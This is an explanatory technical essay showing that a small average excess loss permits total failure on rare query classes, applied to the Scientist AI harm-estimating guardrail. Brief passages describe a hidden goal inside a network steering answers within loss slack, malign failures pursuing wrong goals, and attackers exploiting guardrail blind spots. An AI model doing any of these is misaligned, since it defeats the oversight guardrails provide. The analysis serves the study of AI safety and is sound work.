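# Why Markov-style error bounds say nothing about query classes rarer than the excess loss

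## Average loss, error thresholds and Markov's inequality

Markov's inequality is an elementary result in probability theory which shows that if a quantity is never negative and its average is small, it can be large only rarely. Training a machine learning model reduces its average loss, a penalty for inaccurate answers, while the people who deploy the model want to know how many of its answers are badly off. Markov's inequality gives an upper limit on that number from the average loss, without any assumption about how the model works inside.

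The ceiling matters for an AI safety proposal called Scientist AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed building an AI system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. Much of their case for its safety depends on how closely a trained model approaches an ideal one. They suggest using it as a guardrail, among other uses. Before an AI agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm. The action goes ahead only if the estimate is below some limit, so a single underestimate could allow a very harmful action.

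### The predictor and its target

A guardrail might handle a yes/no query such as whether a plan will cause serious harm. A *predictor*, Q, is a trained model that returns a probability for each query, here the probability of "yes". The *target posterior*, P, is the probability that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give after starting from a fixed prior over explanations of the world and updating it on the training data by Bayes' rule, with unlimited computation time. If P = 0.3 and Q = 0.01 for this plan, the predictor's estimate of the risk is thirty times too low.

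"Too low" here means lower than P, the ideal reasoner's probability. The ideal reasoner can also be wrong, because the data are thin or the prior is bad. A predictor that matched P on every query would share all of the ideal reasoner's mistakes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the formal treatment of Scientist AI, sets that problem aside as a separate one.

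We can measure the gap between Q and P with log loss. A predictor that gave probability Q to "yes" scores −ln Q if the answer is yes and −ln(1 − Q) if it is no, and lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If the plan proves harmful, the predictor scores 4.61 nats and the target posterior 1.20. If the plan proves harmless, the predictor scores 0.01 and the target posterior 0.36. Because the worse forecast can score better on a single outcome, a fair comparison weights the two outcomes by P. The predictor then does worse by 0.3 × 3.40 − 0.7 × 0.35, or about 0.78 nats.

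This weighted difference is the *per-query excess loss*, L. In general it is the predictor's expected score minus the target posterior's own expected score:

L = [−P ln Q − (1 − P) ln(1 − Q)] − [−P ln P − (1 − P) ln(1 − P)]

Collecting terms gives

L = P ln(P/Q) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − Q)).

The second line is the two-outcome case of the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the target posterior to the predictor, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. (With more than two outcomes, one adds up P ln(P/Q) over all of them.)

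L is never negative, and everything that follows depends on this. The proof uses the fact that ln z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z, with equality only at z = 1. Flip the fractions in the formula and apply the fact to each term:

−L = P ln(Q/P) + (1 − P) ln((1 − Q)/(1 − P)) ≤ (Q − P) + (P − Q) = 0.

So L ≥ 0, and L = 0 only when Q = P, which means that every answer other than the target posterior does worse in expectation.

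For a plan with P = 0.3, the excess loss runs as follows.

| Predictor's answer, Q | Excess loss, L (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.006 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.78 |
| 0.001 | 1.46 |

The measure is asymmetric: swapping the numbers, so that P = 0.01 and Q = 0.3, lowers L from 0.78 to 0.31. Confidently dismissing a real risk gives a higher loss than raising a false alarm of the same size, which is useful in a guardrail.

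### From one query to the average

A deployed predictor answers some queries far more often than others, and the *query distribution* records how often each one occurs. Bengio and colleagues use one query distribution for training and another for deployment, and the two may differ. The *excess loss*, ε, is the average of L over whichever distribution is being considered. In the 2026 design, the training objective is such an average, a weighted sum of per-query losses. The design does not require log loss, though log loss would work, because an average of nonnegative terms can be zero only if L is zero on every query with nonzero probability.

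We can infer little about any single answer from the average loss until we choose an *error threshold*, t, the value of L at or above which an answer counts as bad. Choosing it takes some judgement. Pinsker's inequality, L ≥ 2(P − Q)², guarantees that an answer with L below 0.02 nats lies within ten percentage points of P. A threshold of 0.5 nats is much laxer. For the plan with P = 0.3, any answer between about 3% and 77% passes. The threshold also doesn't correspond exactly to a guardrail's decisions. For example, suppose a guardrail blocks plans with a harm probability above 5%. If P = 0.06 and Q = 0.04, it wrongly allows the plan, even though L is less than 0.005 nats.

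### Markov's inequality

For any quantity L that is never negative and has average ε, and for any t above zero,

P(L ≥ t) ≤ ε/t.

The P on the left denotes probability over the query distribution. It is unrelated to the target posterior. By the same inequality, at most a tenth of a population can have ten times the average income or more.

To prove the inequality, let B equal 1 on queries where L ≥ t and 0 on all others. Then L ≥ tB on every query, because L ≥ t where B is 1 and L ≥ 0 where B is 0. Averaging both sides over the queries gives ε ≥ t × P(L ≥ t), and dividing by t gives P(L ≥ t) ≤ ε/t.

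Suppose training has reduced ε to 0.001 nats and the threshold is 0.5 nats. Then at most 0.001/0.5 = 0.2% of answers are bad. With the stricter threshold of 0.02 nats, the bound rises to 5%. At a threshold of 0.0005 nats, the bound is 200%, which is *vacuous*, meaning that it rules nothing out.

No bound based on ε alone can be tighter than Markov's inequality. A predictor with L equal to 0.5 nats on 0.2% of queries and zero on the rest has an average of exactly 0.001, so it reaches the bound. But the inequality doesn't restrict where the bad answers fall. For a class of queries, such as those about engineered pathogens, the *class mass*, p, is the share of all queries that belong to the class, and the *class error rate*, r, is the share of queries within it that get bad answers. Markov's inequality caps only the overall share of bad answers, so if p is small enough, r can be 100%.

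### Why a unique minimum matters, and why training misses it

In the Scientist AI proposal, the target posterior is the only minimum of the training objective. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that the posterior over theories is the only distribution proportional to the prior times the likelihood of the data, so a training loss of exactly zero identifies it uniquely. The 2026 paper formally requires the objective to be zero at the target posterior P and positive for every other predictor.

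The loss should have a single minimum so that hidden goals in the network can't influence its answers. Suppose that on some query the answers 10% and 60% had equal loss. Training would not favor either one, so a goal-directed process inside the network, if one had formed, could choose whichever answer pushed events toward its goal without raising the loss. The 2025 paper describes such leeway as "degrees of freedom" to influence the world. When each query has one correct probability, the leeway disappears, because any departure from P raises the loss. The argument covers only the network's outputs. A predictor with zero excess loss gives the answers determined by the prior and the data, whatever happens inside it.

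Ensuring that each query has a unique answer takes some work, even in theory. A conditional probability is a ratio, and if a query assumes something impossible, the ratio is zero over zero and any answer fits. Bengio and colleagues would exclude such contradictory queries. Self-fulfilling forecasts are a different problem. Publishing an election prediction may change the result, and two different predictions might each come true if published. The 2025 paper's remedy is to ask about a hypothetical world in which the answer has no effect. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues instead model the release of an answer as an intervention in the world, which keeps P single-valued. They leave any choice between self-consistent forecasts to separate code with explicit, audited rules.

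The posterior itself might give weight to theories that contain a hidden agenda, in which case matching P exactly would not solve the problem. Part of the 2025 paper's reply is that such theories are longer. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" cut a theory's prior probability by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the paper argues that the additions should also worsen the theory's fit to the data. This gives reason to expect the problem to be small but falls well short of a proof, and the paper calls for more research on it.

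Even if we grant all of this, the conclusion holds only at the exact minimum, which no real training run reaches. The 2025 paper acknowledges that compute is always finite, "leaving room for unexpected behavior", and compares training to a person with an altimeter and very poor sight trying to find every mountain in the world. The searcher may miss a mountain, which corresponds to missing a good theory, or may find it and misjudge its peak. More compute should bring the predictor closer to P. In the meantime, the paper suggests putting confidence intervals around harm estimates and holding uncertain plans to a stricter limit.

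So ε is positive, and many predictors share any given positive value, with errors in different places. The 2026 paper addresses whether training could pass through dangerous predictors on its way to the minimum, using theorems that require assumptions beyond a small loss. Someone who knows only ε has to rely on Markov's inequality.

### Average-case and worst-case performance

In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. In his model, an agent works through a series of episodes and earns a reward in each, but a single catastrophic episode means the agent has failed. The model therefore describes a learning algorithm with two separate numbers, the probability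 of catastrophe and the total reward if no catastrophe occurs. If they were combined into one average, high rewards in ordinary episodes could offset a catastrophe.

Keeping the second number high is a standard machine learning problem, but the first is much harder to control. Christiano noted that one could in principle search every possible environment for a catastrophe, add each one found to the training data with a penalty, and repeat until none remained. This process provably finishes for a competent learner, but the search is exponentially large.

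Two years later Christiano argued that if a powerful system can quickly cause irreversible damage, good average-case performance on the training distribution is not enough. We also need a guarantee that even its rare failures will never be too bad. Christiano most wanted to rule out "malign" failures, such as when a system keeps acting competently toward the wrong goal. Christiano did not ask for perfection in the worst case, since some failures are "benign", such as when a system behaves erratically in a situation it cannot handle.

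Christiano later described the opposite situation, in which the average really is all that matters. A setting is *low-stakes* if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Mistakes then do limited harm before the developers collect new data and retrain. Let ρ be the most value that a single decision can destroy, k the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to fall short of a well-behaved system by no more than a constant times ρk√T. Take k = 1, a million decisions and a constant of 1, and the permitted shortfall is 1,000ρ. If each decision can destroy at most a millionth of everything at stake, that comes to a tenth of one percent. If one decision can destroy all of it, the permitted shortfall is a thousand times everything there is to lose, and the bound is vacuous. (For neural networks even the low-stakes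 bound is a hope. The theorems behind it cover a simpler class of problems, those with convex losses.)

A *high-stakes query* is one on which one or a few bad answers could cause serious harm. Guardrails exist to handle these queries. Answers to these queries are also hard to check with the usual method, a *spot-check*, which means grading a random sample of n answers and bounding the error rate, with some chance δ that the bound is wrong. Spot-checks work well for an overall average, to which common queries contribute most.

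*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, applies the same concern to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It considers a technique that fits a simplified statistical model to a network's internal activity and uses the divergence to measure fit. Because the divergence is an expectation, the fitting process may favour features that account for typical behaviour. The document's example is a "lethality" feature, which might reveal a lot about the chance of catastrophe but be almost useless for modelling what the network does on typical inputs.

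## When the average allows every rare query to be answered badly

Markov's inequality caps the share of bad answers across all queries, and a cap for any one class follows in two steps. Write L_in for the average loss on queries inside a class of mass p, and L_out for the average loss on all other queries. Each group contributes to the excess loss in proportion to its size:

ε = p × L_in + (1 − p) × L_out.

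Because L is never negative, L_out is at least zero, and dropping its term can only lower the right-hand side. That leaves ε ≥ p × L_in, so the average loss inside the class is at most ε/p. Markov's inequality, applied to the class alone, then bounds the class error rate:

r ≤ L_in/t ≤ ε/(pt).

An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound becomes vacuous once ε/(pt) reaches 1. This happens when

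p ≤ ε/t.

With ε = 0.001 nats and t = 0.5 nats, as before, the bound allows at most 0.2% of all answers to be bad, but they can all fall in one class. If that class makes up 10% of queries, at most 2% of its answers can be bad. If it makes up 1%, up to 20% can be. If it makes up 0.2% or less, every answer in it can be bad.

More training shrinks the largest unprotected class only in proportion to ε, so halving ε halves that class's size. If ε keeps falling toward zero, any class of fixed size eventually gains some protection, but at every positive ε some smaller class has none.

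### A predictor that reaches the limit

No proof can improve the bound, because some predictors reach it. If a predictor has a loss of exactly t on every query in the class and zero everywhere else, its average loss is p × t. When p ≤ ε/t, that average is at most ε, even though the predictor answers every query in the class badly.

The earlier predictor, with a loss of 0.5 nats on 0.2% of queries and zero on the rest, answers every query in a rare class badly if those 0.2% form the class. For example, when the target posterior is 0.9, an answer of about 0.425 has a loss of 0.5 nats.

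For a class above the limit, we can assign loss t to a share ε/(pt) of its queries and zero to every other query. The average is then p × ε/(pt) × t = ε, so the bound is also tight for such a class, provided the class can be divided to give that share.

The construction needs an answer with a loss of exactly t, and under log loss one always exists. If P is above zero, L rises continuously from zero without limit as Q moves from P toward 0, so it must equal t at some point. The construction doesn't establish whether a real neural network would learn such a pattern of answers, only that no tighter bound follows from ε and p alone.

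### The limit under log loss

We can also calculate how large a class could receive a particular wrong answer. If every query in a class gets an answer with loss L, the class can make up as much as ε/L of all queries. The table uses ε = 0.001 nats and a service that handles ten million queries a day. The last column gives the number of plans that would be harmful if the target posterior were right.

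| Target posterior, P | Predictor's answer, Q | Excess loss, L (nats) | Largest class that can fail entirely | Bad answers per day | Harmful plans among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 3.82 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 3,800) | 2,600 | 2,400 |
| 0.9 | 0.000001 | 12.1 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 12,000) | 830 | 740 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.148 | 6.8 × 10⁻³ (1 in 150) | 68,000 | 3,400 |

A guardrail that blocks any plan with a harm probability above 2% would stop all of these plans if it used P, but none of them if it used Q.

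The loss grows only logarithmically as an answer becomes more extreme. For a plan with P = 0.9, an answer of one in a million is ten thousand times lower than an answer of 1%, but its loss is only about three times higher. Each further tenfold drop in the answer adds P × 2.30 nats, or about 2.07 nats here. A class that appears once a day among ten million daily queries has a mass of 10⁻⁷, so the bound doesn't protect it unless each wrong answer has a loss of more than 10,000 nats. With P = 0.9, that would take an answer of about 10⁻⁴⁸⁰⁰.

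Understating a small risk adds little expected log loss for a different reason. Log loss penalizes a low estimate only when the harm occurs. If a plan with P = 0.05 proves harmful, the answer 0.001 scores 3.91 nats worse than the target posterior, but this happens only 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, the low estimate scores 0.05 nats better. The expected excess loss is therefore 0.196 − 0.048 = 0.148 nats.

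When both numbers are small, the excess loss is close to

L ≈ P × [ln(P/Q) − 1 + Q/P].

The bracket depends only on the ratio of P to Q. For a fiftyfold understatement it is about 2.93, so the loss is about 2.93 × P. At the same ratio, a risk fifty times smaller gives a loss about fifty times smaller. With P = 0.001 and Q = 0.00002, L is about 0.003 nats, and the class can make up 34% of all queries. If every query has a risk of one in 3,000, the predictor can understate all of them fiftyfold and still have an average loss below 0.001 nats.

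This matters most for guardrails against the worst harms. For plans that might kill millions of people, the limit on risk should be very low, perhaps one in 10,000. The guardrail should then block a plan with a risk of one in 3,000. If the predictor estimated that risk as one in 150,000, the guardrail would allow the plan, and the error would add about a thousandth of a nat to the predictor's expected loss on that query.

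The last column of the table also follows from the formula. The loss per harmful plan is L/P, which for small risks is the bracketed term. Each missed harm therefore adds roughly the same loss whether it comes from a few very dangerous plans or from many slightly dangerous ones. The example with P = 0.05 has 26 times as many bad answers as the one with P = 0.9 and Q = 0.01, but only about 1.4 times as many harmful plans.

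### Bounds on other features of the loss

The average is only one summary of how losses vary across queries. Someone might hope that a summary more sensitive to large losses would protect rare classes. A natural candidate is the k-th moment, m_k, which is the average of L raised to the power k. Since L ≥ t exactly when Lᵏ ≥ tᵏ, Markov's inequality applied to Lᵏ gives

P(L ≥ t) ≤ m_k/tᵏ.

The argument for a single class still works with the same substitution. The class error rate is at most m_k/(p tᵏ), so a class is unprotected when p ≤ m_k/tᵏ.

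Suppose that, besides ε = 0.001, we somehow knew that the second moment was at most 0.0001.

| Loss of the bad answer (nats) | Limit from the average | Limit from the second moment | Bad answers per day under the second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.82 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 69 |
| 12.1 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 |
| 0.148 | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | 4.6 × 10⁻³ | 46,000 |

Knowing the second moment helps a great deal against large losses but very little against understated small risks, because squaring increases a loss of 12.1 and shrinks a loss of 0.148. In this example, the second moment gives a tighter limit than the average only for losses above m₂/ε, or 0.1 nats.

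Getting a small second moment is also harder than it looks. Squaring each log-loss score during training moves the minimum away from the target posterior. For a plan with P = 0.05, the answer with the lowest expected squared score is about 0.23, so the resulting predictor would exaggerate small risks like this one more than fourfold.

Moment bounds are a special case of a more general inequality. Mey (2020), in *A Note on High-Probability Versus In-Expectation Guarantees of Generalization Bounds*, gave a version that works for any increasing, nonnegative function of the loss, including exponentials. Mey was concerned with a different source of chance, the random draw of training data, and how often an unlucky sample produces a poor predictor. Mey observed that Markov's inequality is probably not ideal for that purpose. If δ is the permitted chance of failure, Markov's bound on the loss grows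 as 1/δ, whereas bounds in learning theory usually grow as ln(1/δ).

With ε = 0.001 and δ at one in a million, Markov's inequality guarantees only that the loss stays below 1,000 nats. If losses followed an exponential distribution with the same average, the bound would be 0.014 nats. The sharper bounds in learning theory typically rely on averaging over many independent examples, which makes extreme results unlikely. The losses of one fixed predictor on different queries are not averaged in this way, so they need not follow an exponential distribution.

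A more basic obstacle is that moments, exponentials and every other summary of the losses leave out which queries the losses fall on. For any predictor and any class of mass p, we can swap the losses in the class with those of the highest-loss queries that together have mass p. This is possible because, on any query whose target posterior is above zero, we can choose an answer that produces any given loss. Each loss still occurs as often as before, so the average, every moment and every percentile stay the same, but the worst answers now all fall in the class.

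If a bound allows a share p of all answers to be bad, it allows every answer in a class of that size to be bad. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, surveyed many alternatives to the average and treated each as a property of the loss distribution, so the swap leaves them all unchanged. Conditional value-at-risk, for instance, is the average loss over the worst part of the distribution. If the worst 0.1% of queries have an average loss of at most 0.1 nats, they add at most 0.0001 nats to the overall average. If each bad answer has a loss of 3.82 nats, every answer in a class can still be bad when the class makes up less than 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ of all queries, or about 260 queries a day.

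The exception is a bound on the maximum loss, which ensures that every query has a loss below t, even in the rarest class. But this is a worst-case guarantee, which a small average loss was supposed to replace.

### Permitted failures and likely failures

A predictor with a loss of 0.001 nats on every query also has ε = 0.001, and none of its answers is bad at any of the thresholds used here. The class bound holds both for this predictor and for one that fails an entire class, so we can't tell from ε alone which we have. When p ≤ ε/t, total failure on the class is possible, but the bound doesn't give its probability.

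Still, a predictor that fails this way need not be contrived. It may simply never have learned to recognize dangerous plans, and so answer 1% to every query about whether a plan is harmful. Suppose 1% of plans are harmful overall, but the risk is just under 1% for most plans and 90% for a class with a mass of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴. The predictor's average excess loss is then just under 0.001 nats, nearly all of it from that class.

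This predictor is also perfectly calibrated, meaning that 1% of the plans to which it gives a 1% chance of harm turn out harmful. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) makes the same point about text, noting that a model that ignores the context and always predicts each word's overall frequency is fully calibrated but misses almost everything useful. Good calibration across all queries therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions on a rare class either.

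Learning to recognize the class would improve this predictor's average by only a thousandth of a nat. That is some reason to worry about rare classes in particular, since training works by lowering the average, and doing better on a rare class barely lowers it. Holland and Tanabe list related cases, including classifiers with the lowest possible overall error that do very poorly on a small minority class. On the other hand, a network that learns general facts about biology from common queries may apply them correctly to rare ones. We can't tell from the size of the class which effect is stronger.

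Real models do make errors unevenly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared copies of the same model trained from different random starting points. Pooling the copies' predictions lowers the loss by at most their average excess loss. The researchers found that this reduction can be several times larger on specialized material, such as chess games, folk tunes, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, than on ordinary web text. This is evidence that excess loss can be concentrated in particular kinds of text, but it is far from showing that models fail completely on any class.

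Bengio and colleagues recognize this gap in the 2026 paper on Scientist AI. They define a failure of "epistemic caution" as a query on which the predictor is confident and the target posterior is not. With their margin set to 0.05, this includes any query where the predictor's probability Q is below 2.5% but the target posterior P is above 5%, or where Q is above 97.5% but P is below 95%. They prove that the share of such queries goes to zero as training continues, assuming the predictor converges to the target posterior on deployment queries.

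The class bound shows how slowly that share might fall. Under log loss, the failure of this kind with the smallest excess loss has P at 5% and Q at 2.5%, a loss of about 0.01 nats. With an average excess loss of 0.001 nats, up to 10% of all queries could therefore be failures. To guarantee that fewer than one query in a million is a failure, ε would have to be below about 10⁻⁸ nats.

Bengio and colleagues call their guarantee "distributional". After any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on some uncommon queries. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when experiments reach untested conditions, and they suggest being more conservative where safety is at stake. Their main safety theorem covers harms that require many coordinated errors, which is an additional assumption about the harm and the predictor. It excludes harm from uncoordinated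 mistakes caused by limited data or computation.

### Excess loss in recent language models

The excess loss of 0.001 nats in these examples is illustrative. For comparison, we can estimate the excess loss of large language models, which train on a similar objective. These models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and their log loss is the sum of two parts. The irreducible loss, or floor, comes from real unpredictability in the text. The rest is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of next tokens to the model's predictions, which has the same form as ε but with many possible outcomes instead of two.

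Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the losses of many public models on 96 passages of web text collected in August 2026. Using recent text reduces the chance that a model saw the passages in training. Nobody can measure the floor directly, so they estimated it by fitting curves of loss against model size in five groups of models. Their best estimate was 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. A byte is roughly one character of English text.

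Subtracting the floor from the measured losses gives the excess.

| Model | Measured loss (nats per byte) | Excess at the best estimate of the floor | Excess across the range of floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | 0.078 | 0.061–0.135 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.366 | 0.048 | 0.032–0.105 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.340 | 0.023 | 0.007–0.080 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 0.016 | 0–0.074 |

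The true floor can't lie above a loss that some model has already achieved, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues capped their range for it at the lowest loss they measured. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had that loss, so its zero comes from the cap and does not mean that the model might be perfect.

Qwen2.5's tokens average about 4.8 bytes, so its excess is about 0.37 nats per token. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro's tokens are about as long, its excess is about 0.08 nats per token, which is eighty times the figure used in the examples. At that level, about 2% of all tokens could have a loss of 3.82 nats, or more than half could have a loss of 0.148 nats.

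These figures are rough, mainly because the floor is uncertain. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) states that separating out the excess requires an extremely accurate estimate of the floor. In an analysis of six Pythia models, leaving the floor out of the fitted curve changed the estimated rate of improvement by nearly a factor of two.

The estimated floor also depends on the formula. In *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025), the commonly used Chinchilla formula gave a floor well above zero for computer code, while the newer Farseer formula gave one close to zero. One argument for a near-zero floor is that most long passages occur only once in the training data, so the data contain only one continuation for each. This is weak support for a low floor on new text, because seeing one continuation doesn't show that no other was possible. If the floor were zero on web text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's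 whole loss, about 1.6 nats per token, would be excess.

The figures for language models and the ε for Scientist AI also measure excess loss against different baselines. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) takes the floor to be the Bayes-optimal loss, the loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Scientist AI's target posterior comes from a finite set of data, so it would usually have some excess loss by this measure. The figures for language models thus combine the model's distance from the target posterior with the posterior's distance from the true probabilities. If the posterior's uncertainty is accurate, the two distances add up on average, and the figures overstate the ε that matters for Scientist AI.

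Suppose we want to guarantee that, in a class making up one in a million queries, at most 1% of answers are as bad as assigning probability 0.01 where P assigns 0.9. This requires an ε below 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ × 3.82, or about 4 × 10⁻⁸ nats. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated excess per token is about two million times higher, so even if the estimate is much too high, the true excess would still be far above this limit.

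Larger models alone are unlikely to close a gap of that size. In the curves that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted, excess loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, with exponents between about 0.19 and 0.31 for the public models. Cutting the excess tenfold therefore takes roughly 1,600 times as many parameters at the fastest rate and more than 100,000 times as many at the slowest. A predictor trained for a narrower purpose might improve faster.

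### Loss per token and loss per query

Published losses for language models are averages over tokens. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), for example, defines the loss as the mean over all positions in a passage. A guardrail's decision may depend on just one of those positions, where the model predicts "yes" or "no" after reading a long description of a plan.

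Averaging over tokens dilutes errors in the verdict. Suppose each query is a 1,000-token passage whose last token is the verdict, and the average excess loss is 0.001 nats per token. The excess loss then averages 1 nat per passage, and all of it could fall on the verdict. If a bad verdict adds 3.82 nats, as when the model answers 0.01 and the target posterior is 0.9, then 26% of all verdicts could be that bad, compared with 0.026% when each query counted once.

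At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated excess loss of 0.08 nats per token, the total for a passage of about 1,000 tokens is about 80 nats. The model could give every verdict a probability of one in a million where the target posterior is 0.9 and use only a fraction of that total, so a per-token loss this size places no limit on the verdicts. A useful bound needs the average excess loss at the verdict position alone.

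The Scientist AI objective avoids this dilution because each query has one answer and the average is taken over queries. But Bengio and colleagues trained no predictor on this objective. Their paper is theoretical, so it gives no value for ε, and the published losses of language models can't be used instead.

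## Extra assumptions that could protect a rare class

A small average loss does not rule out large errors on rare classes, so any guarantee for them needs a further assumption. The 2026 paper on Scientist AI makes several assumptions that might help, though it makes most of them for other reasons.

One assumption that could protect a rare class is the convergence assumption behind the paper's result on epistemic caution. Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training continues, the share of deployment queries on which Q and P differ by more than some margin goes to zero, and that the margin does too. In the case described earlier, a failure requires Q and P to differ by more than 2.5 percentage points. Once the margin drops below 2.5 points, every failure is therefore among the queries whose share is going to zero.

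The assumption does not specify how fast the share falls. Suppose 10% of deployment queries are failures and each tenfold increase in compute halves that share. It would then take about 17 tenfold increases before the failures became too few to fill a class with a mass of one in a million. The paper also defines a version of epistemic caution for a fixed amount of training. This version caps the share of failures at a chosen level, but any class rarer than that level can still fail entirely.

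### Giving safety queries a fixed share of training

Developers can make a rare class less rare in training. This is easier for a guardrail than for most systems, because its queries have a recognizable form. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, gives an example in which a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they will. Before releasing that answer, the system obtains estimates of the probability of a designated harm if it releases the answer and if it doesn't. In the example the first estimate is 30%, so the system withholds the answer.

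Bengio and colleagues require the training objective to give such safety queries a minimum share, τ_s, of the total weight. The class must include every query whose released answer could change the probability of the harm. They require τ_s to be above zero but don't suggest a value.

With this coverage floor, safety queries have a mass of at least τ_s in training. If ε is the average excess loss over the training queries with their new weights, the class bound becomes

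r ≤ ε/(τ_s t).

With ε = 0.001, τ_s = 0.01 and t = 3.82, at most 2.6% of safety queries can get an answer of 0.01 or lower where the target posterior is 0.9. Each release decision uses the answers to two safety queries, so up to 5.2% of decisions could involve a bad answer. Bengio and colleagues do not state this bound or use Markov's inequality in their paper. They introduce the floor so that the training loss reflects disagreement with P about harm.

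Changing the weights doesn't change which predictor minimizes the loss, because the target posterior is the best answer to every query. The new weights affect only how a predictor with limited capacity distributes its errors across queries. They can raise ε if safety queries are harder than the ones they replace.

The floor helps much more with dangers that P rates as likely than with understated small risks. The table shows the largest possible share of bad answers among safety queries, again with ε = 0.001.

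| Target posterior, P | Predictor's answer, Q | Safety queries have 1% of the weight | 10% of the weight | All of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 2.6% | 0.26% | 0.026% |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 68% | 6.8% | 0.68% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 150,000 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The last row has no limit, even with all the weight on safety queries, because each error costs slightly less than 0.001 nats.

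A floor also works only for harms that someone has thought of, because the designers must first specify the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues describe how to do this as an important and very difficult question, which they do not resolve. A predictor that receives many queries about toxins may still do badly on a kind of harm that nobody listed. The approach is also somewhat circular, because deciding whether a released answer could change the probability of harm already requires predicting the answer's consequences.

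The same problem recurs within the class. If a subclass makes up a share s of the safety queries, its mass in training is τ_s × s, and its bound is vacuous when s is at or below ε/(τ_s t). With the numbers above, the model can fail on every query about a type of danger that accounts for 2.6% or less of the safety queries. If developers divided the class into named types and gave each an equal share of the 1%, they could have at most 38 types before every bound became vacuous, and at most three if they wanted to guarantee an error rate below 10% in each.

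The bound also applies only to the mix of safety queries in training, which may differ from the mix in deployment. If no query is more than ten times as common among safety queries in deployment as among those in training, the error rate in deployment is at most ten times the training bound, or 26%. At a factor of 39, the bound is vacuous. An attacker who finds one query that the guardrail gets wrong can submit it repeatedly, which makes the factor enormous. The paper leaves adversarial queries for future work.

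Even without an attacker, a guardrail has to judge actions that agents have rarely or never taken. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) shows that an agent relying on an approximate predictor can still evaluate other courses of action poorly when the predictor is accurate in the situations the agent's usual behavior produces. What the agent learns after a rare action can also amplify errors in later predictions.

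The same paper proves a counterpart of the class bound for whole environments. In this theory, the ideal predictor's prior gives an environment a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the environment's shortest description. If the approximation stays within η of the ideal on average, infinitely many environments can still have an excess error of order η × 2ᴷ, times a factor that depends on the agent's policy. Ten more bits of description therefore raise the possible error about a thousandfold.

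### Guarantees for many groups at once

Developers may not need to name each dangerous class separately, as long as it belongs to a family of classes they can describe. In *multi-group learning*, a single predictor must do nearly as well on every group in the family as the best model for that group from some comparison set. The groups can overlap, and there can be infinitely many. For example, the family might include every group of patients that a small decision tree could pick out from medical records.

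The rarer a group is, the more training examples are needed to guarantee a given excess error within it. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, weights each group's excess error by the group's mass. If this weighted error is at most e, the excess error within a group of mass p is at most e/p, the same form as the bound for a rare class. Guaranteeing an excess error of at most a within the group therefore requires e = p × a. The number of examples grows as 1/e², or 1/(p²a²).

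Okoroafor also gives better rates for special cases. If each input belongs to only a few groups and the developers can list them, the number of examples needed grows as 1/(pa²). This is roughly how many draws it takes to collect enough examples from one group, since a class of mass p appears on average once in every 1/p draws. If some model in the comparison set is also right about everything in each group, the number grows as 1/(pa).

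The table uses an excess error of one percentage point (a = 0.01). It leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and a multiplier for the complexity of the groups and models, so it is useful mainly for comparing entries.

| Class mass, p | General case | Few groups per input | Few groups per input, and a perfect model for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁸ | 10⁶ | 10⁴ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10¹² | 10⁸ | 10⁶ |
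| 1 in a million | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁸ |

Guarantees in earlier work also depend on group size. *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability* (2021) covers only groups above a minimum mass and allows the number of examples to grow polynomially in the inverse of that mass. *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021) gives each group its own bound, which tightens with more training examples from that group.

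All these guarantees compare the predictor with the best available model, whereas the class bound compares it with the target posterior. If no model in the comparison set can recognize a dangerous plan, a predictor that also can't recognize such a plan satisfies the guarantee.

*Multicalibration* instead requires that, within every group, among the queries that get a given probability, the event happens about that often. This would rule out the earlier predictor that gives every plan a 1% chance of harm, even in a class with a mass of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ where the risk is 90%.

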